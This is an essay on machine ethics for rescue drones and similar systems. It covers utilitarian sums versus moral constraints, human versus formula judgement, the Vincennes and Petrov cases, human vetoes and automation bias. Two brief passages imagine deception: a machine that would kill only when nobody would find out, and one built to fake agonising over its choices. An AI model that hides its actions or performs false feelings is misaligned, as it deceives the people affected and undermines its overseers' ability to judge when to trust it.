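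In *Digital Optimization, Utilitarianism, and AI*, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022) apply this to machines. A person can put up with two hard years of studying while she works, because her own life improves afterwards. They argue that nobody may shift burdens between people in the same way, and call this the principle of non-comparability. Doctors must do everything they can for an injured motorcyclist, even if his organs would save several other patients. A judge may not convict an innocent person, even if the conviction would prevent many crimes.

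This objection also counts against Harsanyi's exercise, in which you choose as if you were equally likely to be anyone involved. If you might be the motorcyclist or any of five patients who need his organs, your chance of survival is five in six if the doctors kill the motorcyclist and one in six if they don't. But the actual motorcyclist never agreed to that gamble, and he gains nothing from the fact that he might have been one of the patients.

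A utilitarian can accept that nothing compensates the motorcyclist for dying, and add that the five are separate persons too, whom nothing would compensate either. On this view, one takes separate persons seriously by counting each person's loss at its full value.

Taken literally, non-comparability would also rule out too much. An ambulance service with one free vehicle sends it to a heart attack rather than a sprained ankle, and so treats one person's need as greater than another's. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld surely don't object to that. Their examples all involve doing something to a person for other people's benefit, so a narrower principle would fit these cases better.

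### Should the numbers count?

The philosopher John Taurek went further in his 1977 paper *Should the Numbers Count?* He imagined a supply of medicine that could save either one man, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to decide, because each of the six stands to lose only his own life. He could not see for whom the five deaths would be worse than the one.

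If the drone tossed a coin, each of the seven trapped people would have an equal chance of a visit, and it would save 1.65 people on average. To give them equal chances of survival, it would have to fly to the group of five three times out of four. Everyone would then have a 22.5% chance, and the drone would save 1.575 people on average. Both averages are only modestly below 1.8, but that is because the two options were close. If the drone could certainly save either five people or one, a coin toss would save three on average instead of five, which means about 2,000 extra deaths over a thousand such emergencies.

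One reply to Taurek starts with one person on each side, where tossing a coin seems fair. Then a second person joins the one on the left. If the drone still tosses a coin, it does exactly what it would have done without her, although her life is at stake like everyone else's. Counting her breaks the tie. Taurek could answer that tossing a coin does count her, because it gives her a 50% chance of being saved. I find this answer less convincing than the reply, because she would have had the same chance if nobody had noticed her standing next to the man on the left.

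This argument supports saving the larger group without treating five deaths as one enormous loss, so a person can accept it and still reject utilitarianism, as many philosophers do. They weigh lives against other lives, but not against any number of small inconveniences. Suppose the drone can reach a trapped man only if a city of a million people goes without electricity for an hour. If its software counts each resident's hour without power as one five-hundred-thousandth of a death, the blackout counts as much as two deaths and the drone leaves him there. Any weight above zero gives the same result if the city is large enough.

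Utilitarians answer that we already make such trades. Governments permit speeds on motorways that kill some people and save millions of others a few minutes, and a person with a headache will drive to a shop for tablets at a tiny risk to her life. Their opponents point out that these risks are small for each person, whereas the trapped man will certainly die. That difference matters for a single decision, but it is harder to rely on for a machine that makes millions of them, because a tiny risk taken millions of times will almost certainly kill someone.

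### Killing one to save five

*There is no 'I' in 'Robot'* (Grau, 2010) describes the transplant case, in which a doctor could save five people by taking the organs of one healthy but lonely and unhappy person. A utilitarian calculation favours doing it. Most people think it would be a terrible wrong, because the person has a right not to be used in this way.

In its usual choice, by contrast, the drone doesn't use the people it leaves to die. If it flies to the two, the five die because it can't be in two places at once. One test for use is whether the plan would still work if the victim escaped. In Della Foresta's example it would, because the five need only the empty lane, and the lone passenger might walk away from the wreck. It would also work if the drone saved five people by tipping a slab towards a sixth man and he rolled clear. But the transplant plan fails if the healthy patient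 escapes, and the five die. A constraint against using people therefore rules out the transplant, but ruling out the slab takes a broader constraint against killing people who are in no danger.

Utilitarians have two main replies. The first is that the transplant would not produce the best total, because if doctors did such things, people would stay away from hospitals and far more than five would die. Critics can answer this by stipulating that nobody will ever find out. The second reply is that our feelings about doctors developed in a world where secrets come out and operations fail, so they are a poor guide to a case where neither can happen. This is reasonable, but the transplant still seems wrong to most people even after they have accepted the stipulation.

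The other reply is to accept that the doctor should do it, and to stress that if the doctor refuses, five people die so that one may live. Refusing is most puzzling when it leads to more killings, which a constraint against killing seems meant to prevent. Suppose a murderer will cut up five people for their organs unless you kill one innocent person. A strict constraint forbids you to kill, even though the result is five killings instead of one. If killing is so bad, it is hard to see why we shouldn't minimize it.

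Defenders of constraints answer that the innocent person has a claim against you, and that other people's crimes don't cancel it. This explains how the view can be consistent, but it does less to reassure the five who would die. Many defenders concede that a constraint lapses when enough lives are at stake, perhaps a thousand or a million. A machine with such a constraint needs a specific threshold, and no one has a good way to choose it.

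### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

A utilitarian can hold that the transplant would be right in the imagined case and still want every real doctor to refuse to do it. In 1971 the philosopher Eugene Bales pointed out that a theory of what makes acts right need not also be a method for making decisions. For example, the best investment is the one that will earn the most, but that definition doesn't help anyone pick shares. Bentham had treated his own calculation roughly this way.

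Peter Railton developed the idea in 1984. His "sophisticated consequentialist" wants his life to do as much good as possible, so he does not calculate all the time. A husband who looks after his wife because he loves her will probably do more good than one who calculates each time whether to be kind. He would change his ways if they did harm overall, but he doesn't think about that while looking after her.

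In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare separated two levels of moral reasoning. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple rules, such as not killing and not lying, and feel bad about breaking them. At the critical level, when they have time, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose the rules and to decide what to do when two of them conflict. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and speed of thought and no selfish bias. It could think critically about every act and would not need rules. Human beings need them because they are short of time, badly informed, and prone to persuading themselves that what suits them is best for everyone.

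### Is the machine an archangel?

A machine has some of the archangel's qualities. It can finish a small calculation in a microsecond, and it has no personal ties to the victims. It may still be biased, since people choose its weights and supply its training data, but fatigue and self-interest won't distort its choices. So a utilitarian who tells a tired paramedic to follow the protocol might seem to have less reason to require the same of the drone.

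The machine's sum may also rest on a mistake about the facts. Suppose that in one emergency out of a thousand, killing someone is the only way to save five people. A machine detects every such case, but it also reports one by mistake in 1% of all other emergencies. In 100,000 emergencies it finds 100 real cases, and by killing one person in each it saves a net 400 lives. It also reports 999 false cases and kills one person in each for nothing, so overall it causes 599 more deaths than if it never killed anyone. A utilitarian who knew these figures would give it a firm rule against killing, with no exception for high confidence, because the machine is just as confident in the false cases.

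The figures above cover only honest mistakes. Anyone who wants a particular person dead can also try to trick the machine into believing that killing that person would save five others. This lie would not work on a machine that never kills.

People also need to know what a machine will do. If a fleet of rescue drones saves 1,000 people a year and gains four more lives by killing one person, the whole gain is lost if one trapped person in 200 hides from the drones and dies. A machine could include this loss of trust in its total, but its calculation would then favor killing only when nobody was likely to find out, which would make people trust it even less. A machine that follows a public rule avoids this problem because people know what it will do.

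So a utilitarian's reasons for following rules still apply to machines, and those about manipulation and trust probably apply more strongly to a large fleet than to one paramedic. Few engineers have built machines to follow rules chosen for utilitarian reasons. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 48 designs for ethical machines and found that nearly all the consequentialist ones apply the utilitarian test to each act separately.

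These reasons could weaken as machines improve. In the example, killing has the better expected outcome once the false-alarm rate falls below about 0.4%, provided that nobody lies to the machine or fears it. A utilitarian would then have to reconsider the rule. Someone who believes in constraints would say that the sixth man's right to live never depended on that rate. The two views disagree on this point, even if for now they recommend the same machine.

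### A robot with no life to give up

Some objections to utilitarianism concern the person who has to follow it. Bernard Williams described a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. Williams thought that if the man stops to consider whether morality permits him to prefer his wife, he has had "one thought too many". A theory that demands such impartiality cuts people off from the attachments that make their lives worth living. Grau adds that distinguishing a standard of rightness from a decision procedure doesn't answer this objection. Even if the theory permits the man to act from love, it justifies the permission by its good results, which still seems the wrong sort of reason.

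Grau thinks the objection has much less force against a robot. A robot has no marriage to betray unless its makers give it something similar, so they can build an impartial robot that doesn't have to sacrifice anything. He takes this as a reason not to give robots a human sort of self, because it might be cruel to create a being with its own projects and then require it to set them aside.

Grau's main example is the film *I, Robot* (2004). A robot reaches two people in sinking cars, a policeman with a 45% chance of survival and a young girl with an 11% chance, and saves the policeman. He never forgives it, and says a human being would have known that 11% was enough. Grau considers whether the robot merely miscalculated, since the girl had more life ahead of her. But counting years can still favor saving the policeman. If he has 40 years left and she has 70, the expected gain is 18 years for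 him and 7.7 for her. The policeman seems to object to any calculation, and Grau is not sure that this makes sense.

Grau nevertheless concludes that robots should not treat people as utilitarians would. Rawls's objection concerns the people affected, so engineers can't remove it by redesigning the robot. In the film, the central computer confines people to their homes to stop humanity from destroying itself, and nothing in the plot suggests that its predictions are wrong. Grau would allow utilitarian treatment only among robots that could feel but had no individual identity, much as some people accept it for animals. His remaining objection is a good one if Rawls was right, but it isn't specific to machines, since it applies equally to a utilitarian surgeon.

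### Judgement and reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for objections that would apply to machines as such. They were writing in 2015 about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, but their arguments also apply to other machines. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) reconstructs the first argument as follows: a machine can exercise moral judgement only if somebody can write that judgement down as a complete list of principles, nobody can, so no machine can exercise it. The philosopher John McDowell had argued that however subtle a moral code is, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically seems wrong.

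Philosophical Disquisitions replies that machines can learn from examples without anyone writing down the principles. That reply has become stronger since 2015, because language models now discuss moral cases fluently without a list of principles. But a model can be fluent without having judgement, and a model whose verdict changes when someone relabels the options has not acquired the judgement McDowell had in mind.

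If McDowell is right, utilitarianism itself also has a problem, whoever applies it, because "Maximise total welfare" is a very short code. A utilitarian has to say that we are mistaken when the code seems wrong, and this is the same dispute as the one about the transplant.

The blog also asks whether a machine's lack of moral judgement matters if it makes fewer errors. In its example, a soldier with sound moral judgement chooses the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, while a machine without moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Preferring the soldier would mean fifteen more wrong targets in every hundred decisions.

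Purves and his co-authors' second argument is that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons. They compare it to a sociopath who obeys all the rules of war but is never moved by moral considerations. We would be uneasy about sending him to decide who lives and dies, and they think we should be uneasy about the machine for the same reason. They accept, though, that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh this concern. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the argument altogether. Purves and Jenkins themselves later acknowledged, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (written with Skerker), that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter so much whether a machine or a human kills a soldier.

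The argument seems weak for a rescue. Someone under a collapsed building would surely rather have a 90% chance of rescue by an indifferent drone than a 75% chance with a devoted firefighter. The firefighter deserves more admiration, but that doesn't help the victim. Motives do help us predict what people will do. A man who rescues others only for the reward may stay at home when there is none. But engineers can look for that kind of unreliability in a machine directly, by testing it in many conditions.

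The programmer also has reasons for what the machine does. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, treat her as the moral agent and ask which rules she may ethically put into the machine. If she gives the drone its instructions because she cares about trapped people, the right reasons do lie behind the rescue, though only indirectly.

The argument is stronger when the machine kills. The man under the slab can object, as a rescued person can't, that the machine decided his death without being able to understand what it was taking from him. The programmer didn't consider him either, because she wrote the rule before the emergency. This is a reason to demand much more than a slightly better total before a machine makes such a choice, though it doesn't prove that a machine must never make one.

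### Rules, sums and mixtures

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld object to optimisation in general. They say an engineer can adjust two settings, the value assigned to each outcome and its probability, and the system then maximises the expected value. They call this "Digital Utilitarianism". They find it equally unacceptable whether the system maximises happiness, profit or the preservation of nature, because each version judges an act solely by its consequences.

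But an engineer can remove options before the maximising starts. If she deletes every act that kills someone who was in no danger, the drone cannot choose to tip the slab, but it can still choose among its flights by expected survivors. People can therefore use optimisation as a technique within limits that no utilitarian would accept as fundamental.

The other way to protect the sixth man is to give his death a large weight. If the drone counts a death it causes as *k* ordinary deaths, tipping the slab scores 5 – *k*, against 1.8 for flying to the two, so it refuses to tip the slab if *k* is above 3.2. But with fifty people under the slab instead of five, it refuses only if *k* is above 48.2.

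Hooker and Kim object to how the Andersons' medical programs score duties. They imagine a company that has a manager sent to prison on false testimony because this will please the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, the machine must score the violation of her autonomy at –10,001 to avoid recommending it, but with a single shareholder it need only score it at –2. Hooker and Kim see no reason why respect for one woman should depend on how many people would profit from wronging her. This is a fair criticism of any design that treats a constraint as one more number in the sum.

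One proposal is to use rules that a machine could derive by logic instead of from ethicists' intuitions. It treats every action as a plan of the form "if these conditions hold, do this", where the conditions are the agent's reasons. The agent must be able to rationally believe that her reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Suppose a thief takes a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would lock up its watches and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails the test. A separate principle forbids plans that interfere with other people's ethical plans without their consent, for example by killing or coercing them.

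The result depends on how someone describes the reasons for an act. Hooker and Kim discuss an ambulance driver who switches on his siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. If his reason is described that narrowly, his plan passes, since it would hardly matter if every ambulance driver did the same in such rare circumstances. So Hooker and Kim require the most general description that is still true. The driver's real reason is that it is important to be on time, and if all drivers used sirens whenever punctuality was important, the city would stop them. The requirement makes sense, but somebody has to decide which description is the true one. For a machine, the programmer makes that decision, which brings back some of the intuition that the system was supposed to replace.

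Rules also settle too little in some cases and forbid too much in others. A rule against killing does not determine which group the drone should visit. And if it forbids every act that might kill a bystander, the drone can never take off, because any flight might end in a crash. Suppose the engineer permits flights with up to a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing someone. A fleet that makes 10,000 flights at that limit has a 63% chance of killing at least one person. To choose the limit, she still has to decide how much weight to give deaths against rescues.

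Many designers therefore combine approaches. As Tolmeijer and colleagues explain, a machine may follow rules first and maximise utility only when the rules conflict or give no answer. This works quite well for the drone. It has trouble when every option breaks a rule, as when a car with failed brakes must hit someone. The machine then chooses by utility, and it may pick the very act that the main rule was meant to prevent. If the designers rank neither theory above the other, the machine needs another way to resolve conflicts between them. A mixed design can limit the damage if one theory is wrong, but it does not settle which theory is right.

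### Why people distrust the calculation

Most people dislike machines making these choices at all. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray report nine studies from 2018 with American and Canadian participants. In most, people read about a life-changing decision made by a human or a computer, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that human or computer to make it.

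| Decision | Outcome described | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death driving choices | none | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | none | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child | the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child | the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | four children die | 2.77 | 1.65 |

Even when the results were good, participants found machines' decisions less acceptable than humans' decisions. They thought that the machines were less able to think than the humans and almost entirely unable to feel, and these beliefs statistically accounted for much of the difference. But when a computer spoke in an emotional voice and claimed to have feelings, people found its decision hardly more acceptable than when it spoke flatly.

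People were more willing to involve a computer when a doctor stayed in charge. Asked who should decide about the surgery, 4 people out of 100 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer. Accuracy could matter even more. When the doctor and the computer each had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants picked the computer, but 72% did when its rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. This fits the suggestion that patients care more about surviving than about their rescuer's reasons. But the higher success rate made no clear difference in another version, where each participant rated only one decision-maker.

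Distrust of utilitarians is partly separate from distrust of machines, because people distrust human utilitarians too. An article from the Oxford Martin School describes nine experiments with more than 2,400 participants. Most people would not push the man off the footbridge to save five. Participants considered people who refused to sacrifice him, or others in similar dilemmas, more trustworthy than those who would do it for the greater good, and entrusted more money to those who refused in an economic game. People who approved of the sacrifice but found the decision difficult earned as much trust as those who refused.

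*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with about 2,600 participants. People trusted artificial advisers less than human ones, and trusted both less when the advice was utilitarian. Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with that adviser more often in future than with a human one.

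None of this shows that the advice was wrong. In Bigman and Gray's surgery and missile cases with a described outcome, the computer and the human made the same decision with the same result, so a flaw in the decision can't explain the difference in those ratings. It makes sense to be wary of a friend who would push you off a bridge if the total benefit were large enough, but that is a judgement about whom to rely on, and the friend could still be right about the push. If moral intuitions count as evidence at all, the widespread belief that the push is wrong is some evidence against utilitarianism, but discomfort with the machine that recommends it adds no further evidence.

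A utilitarian still has to count the effects of this distrust. If people refuse treatment that a machine recommends or run from a drone that could have saved them, they die just as they would if the machine had been wrong. A designer could win some trust by making the machine appear to agonise over its choices, as the trusted people in the footbridge experiments did. But the machine would choose as before, so the display would make people worse at judging when to trust it.

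## How reliable are human operators?

Most people would rather leave a life-or-death choice to a human. Suppose the rescue service agrees and has a dispatcher decide which group the drone flies to. Like the drone, she has to decide in time, predict who will survive, weigh one life against another, and refuse any option that is wrong. For about seventy years, psychologists have measured how well experts do such things, and they have found that it depends greatly on the job.

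### Experts and formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. Such a formula takes a few facts about a case, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The dispatcher's formula might use a person's age, the hours they have spent under the rubble and whether they answer when called, with weights fitted to past rescues. Most of the experts in Meehl's studies were clinical psychologists, who forecast such things as academic success and violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the experts' information but still made better forecasts in almost every study.

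Meehl thought one reason was that experts ignore base rates, meaning how common an outcome is. If one person in ten survives under a collapsed concrete floor, the dispatcher should start from a 10% chance of survival, however strong the voice on the phone sounds.

A much larger review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, formulas did better in 63 of the 136 studies, experts did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*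 concludes that formulas almost invariably equal or beat human judgement, but in about half of these studies they only equalled it. When the two are equally accurate, the formula is still preferable if it is cheaper and faster than the expert.

These studies compare predictions that somebody could later check. Kahneman and Klein say a formula needs the right variables, a reliably measurable outcome, many similar past cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change, and must be worth the cost of developing. Forecasts of students' grades easily meet these requirements, but forecasts of survival under rubble meet them only partly because similar rescues are rare and buildings differ.

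An expert may also know something that the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore it. Similarly, the dispatcher might know that the nursery on the second floor closes at noon, so the five warm shapes there at six o'clock can't be children. Meehl worried that people allowed to overrule a formula would find such exceptions far too often.

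### The same case, a different answer

Experts who see the same information twice often reach different conclusions. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed how much this inconsistency reduces their accuracy. He had 29 clinicians use personality test profiles to judge whether 861 patients, whose diagnoses were already on record, were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician he then worked out the formula that best imitated that clinician's judgements, and tested both on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It used only information the clinician also had, so its advantage must have come from applying the clinician's own rules the same way every time.

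The dispatcher could have the same problem. Suppose the five really have a 30% chance, and her estimates are right on average but typically vary by ten percentage points from one day to the next. She sends the drone to the five whenever her estimate is above 36%, which will happen in about 27% of identical emergencies. Each time, she saves an average of 0.3 fewer people than she could have. In a thousand such emergencies, that adds up to about 80 additional deaths, all of which would be avoided by a formula that always used her average estimate.

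A formula's consistency helps only if the estimates it copies are about right on average. If a dispatcher tends to estimate 40% when the true figure is 30%, a formula that copies her will send the drone to the wrong group every time, whereas she will choose the right one about a third of the time by accident. A manufacturer who puts that formula into every drone repeats the mistake in all of them, while a thousand dispatchers would at least make different mistakes.

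Experts also differ from each other. In a 2015 study in *JAMA*, Joann Elmore and colleagues asked 115 American pathologists to diagnose breast biopsies. Their diagnoses matched those of an expert panel 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, in which the cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. A woman with atypia could easily get a different diagnosis from a different pathologist.

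Changing the wording of a moral choice can change people's verdicts. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. The options were the same, but 78% of this group chose the second programme.

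Training in ethics doesn't seem to prevent this. In 2015 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers a version of the disease problem and several trolley cases. The philosophers' answers changed with the wording and order of the cases as much as other academics' did. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these problems did no better, and neither did those whom the researchers made to stop and think first.

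Software that counts expected survivors gives both disease programmes a score of 200, however they are worded. This consistency is an advantage over people, but it doesn't by itself make the score right.

### Commanders who consider one option

Gary Klein instead studied experts who seemed to be good at their jobs. In the 1980s he and two colleagues looked at how commanders of firefighting crews decide what to do. They found that the commanders usually thought of only one option and didn't need another, though the team had expected commanders in a hurry to compare two.

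A commander recognizes a familiar kind of situation, and a plausible action comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out in this building. If it works in his imagination, he does it. If it has a flaw, he tries to fix it, and he moves on to the next most plausible action only if he can't. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making.

This explains how a person can act quickly when a full search is impractical. The commander mentally simulates one plan, which he has learned from years of fighting fires to try first. He works much like a program that stops at the first acceptable option, except that experience has put a good option near the top of his list.

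Kahneman and Klein also describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but researchers identified the signs through careful interviews. Some of the signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A statistician who built a formula from the published signs would have missed the unpublished ones.

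Klein's evidence also has a weakness. Researchers in his field usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and their record of success. These can show that a commander is better than a novice, but not that he chose the best available act, because nobody worked out what that was. If anyone could build a formula for fighting fires, it could outperform even a commander with a fine reputation.

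Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent his career studying the failures of intuition, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning house often gives signs before it collapses, and a fire commander soon learns whether he read them correctly. Traders also get plenty of practice, but public information contains almost no cues to the future price of a single share.

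Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for picking out patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain he could tell how each would turn out. The training school's results showed that his forecasts were almost worthless, but he still felt certain about each new candidate. Experts can also be skilled at one part of a job and not another. An experienced fire crew may have no useful intuitions about a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding.

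The dispatcher's situation only partly meets the two conditions. Large collapses are rare, and she, like the drone, gets little information about the people nobody reached. She may have excellent intuitions about whether a caller is telling the truth, because she tests them every day, but poor intuitions about who will survive under concrete.

Her moral intuitions do worse by this standard. If she sends the drone to two adults instead of five children, she will find out who lived, but no outcome can show whether she should have counted years instead of lives, so practice can't correct how she weighs them. Her experience may still have given her a better understanding than the drone has of what pain and bereavement are like, but it doesn't follow that she has learned how much each should count.

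### The Vincennes and Petrov

Two famous military decisions often serve as arguments about human judgement, one for each side.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Crew members reported that it was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. According to the Navy's investigation, the captain decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after he first heard of a possible threat.

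The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data. The displays made misreading easier because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so somebody had to read it off a smaller one and work out whether it was rising or falling.

A utilitarian calculation would have required strong evidence before firing. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Suppose the captain of the *Vincennes* expected a similar loss if he held fire and the contact was a fighter, and 290 deaths if he fired and it was an airliner. Counting every life equally and leaving out the fighter's crew, he should fire only if the chance of an attack is above 290 ÷ (290 + 37), or about 89%. If the crew had correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing, probably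 no one could have been that confident. But a machine using the crew's mistaken report could also have estimated the chance at more than 89%.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the early-warning centre, judged the warning false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

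Petrov later explained that a real first strike would hardly consist of only five missiles, and that he didn't trust the system, which was new. He was not certain, and long afterwards he put the odds at about fifty-fifty. But he did consider how likely an attack was before the alarm, which Meehl's clinicians failed to do with their own cases. If the chance of an American strike on any given night is 1 in 100,000 and the system gives a false alarm one night in 1,000, an alarm is about a hundred times more likely to be false than real. If, in addition, only one real strike in a hundred would begin with five missiles, an alarm showing five is about ten thousand times more likely to be false. These figures are invented, but a simple program that used anything like them would also have classified the alarm as false.

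The *Vincennes* and Petrov cases can't settle whether people or machines should have the final say. The machine had the better information on the *Vincennes* and Petrov had the better judgement in 1983, but two cases can't show how often either happens. Both are also famous because of how they turned out. An officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would also have been right in 1983, but he would be useless in a real attack. The crew of the *Stark* did not fire, and their hesitation was fatal. Road-safety researchers can compare people with machines over millions of miles, but nobody has a record like that for missile warnings.

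Petrov wasn't relying on trained intuition in Kahneman and Klein's sense either, since no one had practised on a real nuclear attack. He had some good reasons to think the alarm was false, and he was lucky that they were enough.

### A human with a veto

The obvious way to use both is to let the drone recommend a group and the dispatcher overrule it. If the drone chooses wrongly in 10% of emergencies and the dispatcher in 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in 2%. A team could fail that rarely only if someone always knew which of the two to believe.

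In practice, the operator will reverse some of the drone's mistakes and some of its correct decisions. Suppose she catches half of its mistakes and wrongly reverses 6% of its correct decisions. Whether she reduces the number of mistakes over 1,000 emergencies then depends on how often the drone is right on its own.

| Drone's mistakes without her | Mistakes she corrects | Correct decisions she reverses | Mistakes in the end |
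|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 42 | 192 |
| 100 | 50 | 54 | 104 |
| 10 | 5 | 59 | 64 |

A human operator greatly improves a poor machine but makes a very good one worse. To avoid making the best drone worse, she would have to reverse fewer than one in 198 of its correct decisions.

Experiments show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Teams did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but somewhat worse than the better of the two partners alone (*g* = –0.23). Teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner (*g* = –0.54), but better than either partner alone when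 the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46).

In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but people who saw the AI's answers reached only 69%. In a bird identification task with the same design, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI's answers 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, a human veto would help most when people are better at the task than the machine, and least as a last safeguard on an excellent machine.

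Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Teams again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (–0.35), although the second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. The three researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed mistakes by the agents. Still, the new studies hardly overlap with the old ones, so their agreement adds some support to the result.

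Both analyses mostly concern ordinary tasks in which one mistake is about as bad as another, but in a rescue some mistakes are far worse than others. Suppose one of the five mistakes the dispatcher corrects in the last row of the table would have killed 100 people, and each of the 59 good decisions she reverses loses 0.3 lives on average. She then saves at least 100 people and loses about 18. A veto can be worth having even if it raises the number of mistakes, provided she catches the disastrous ones. Petrov is the best example in favor of this arrangement. But a disaster that the machine fails to recognize is usually rare and strange, and the operator may have stopped paying attention by the time it happens.

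### What supervision does to supervisors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of resulting error. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine didn't report it. For example, if the drone doesn't report a third group in the cellar, the dispatcher never asks about one. In an error of commission, the dispatcher follows a recommendation that she had reason to reject.

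*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how omissions could become more common. An AI model told to look for one thing may leave out a different hazard that it would otherwise have reported, and a supervisor who trusts the model will find it hard to notice the omission.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in her paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then ask those people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. The safety driver in Tempe, for example, was watching a video when she needed to take over. Operators also lose the skill they need for taking over, because the machine does the routine work on which they used to practise.

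People who rely on a machine may lose skill within months. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one growth of the kind that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4%. The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so the drop may be due to differences between the patients or to busier doctors. Even so, the result is worrying for anyone who plans to have a human take over in an emergency.

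The American Patriot air-defence system combined most of these problems during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Its crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. A person was in the loop, but the operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire on the Tornado.

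The procedure would have suited a heavy missile attack. In the month of fighting that the board examined, the Patriots faced nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one flight in 10,000, it would still raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and an operator who believed every alarm would be wrong nearly a third of the time. The crews' actual record was better but still bad. They fired at all nine missiles, probably succeeding each time, but also at two friendly aircraft.

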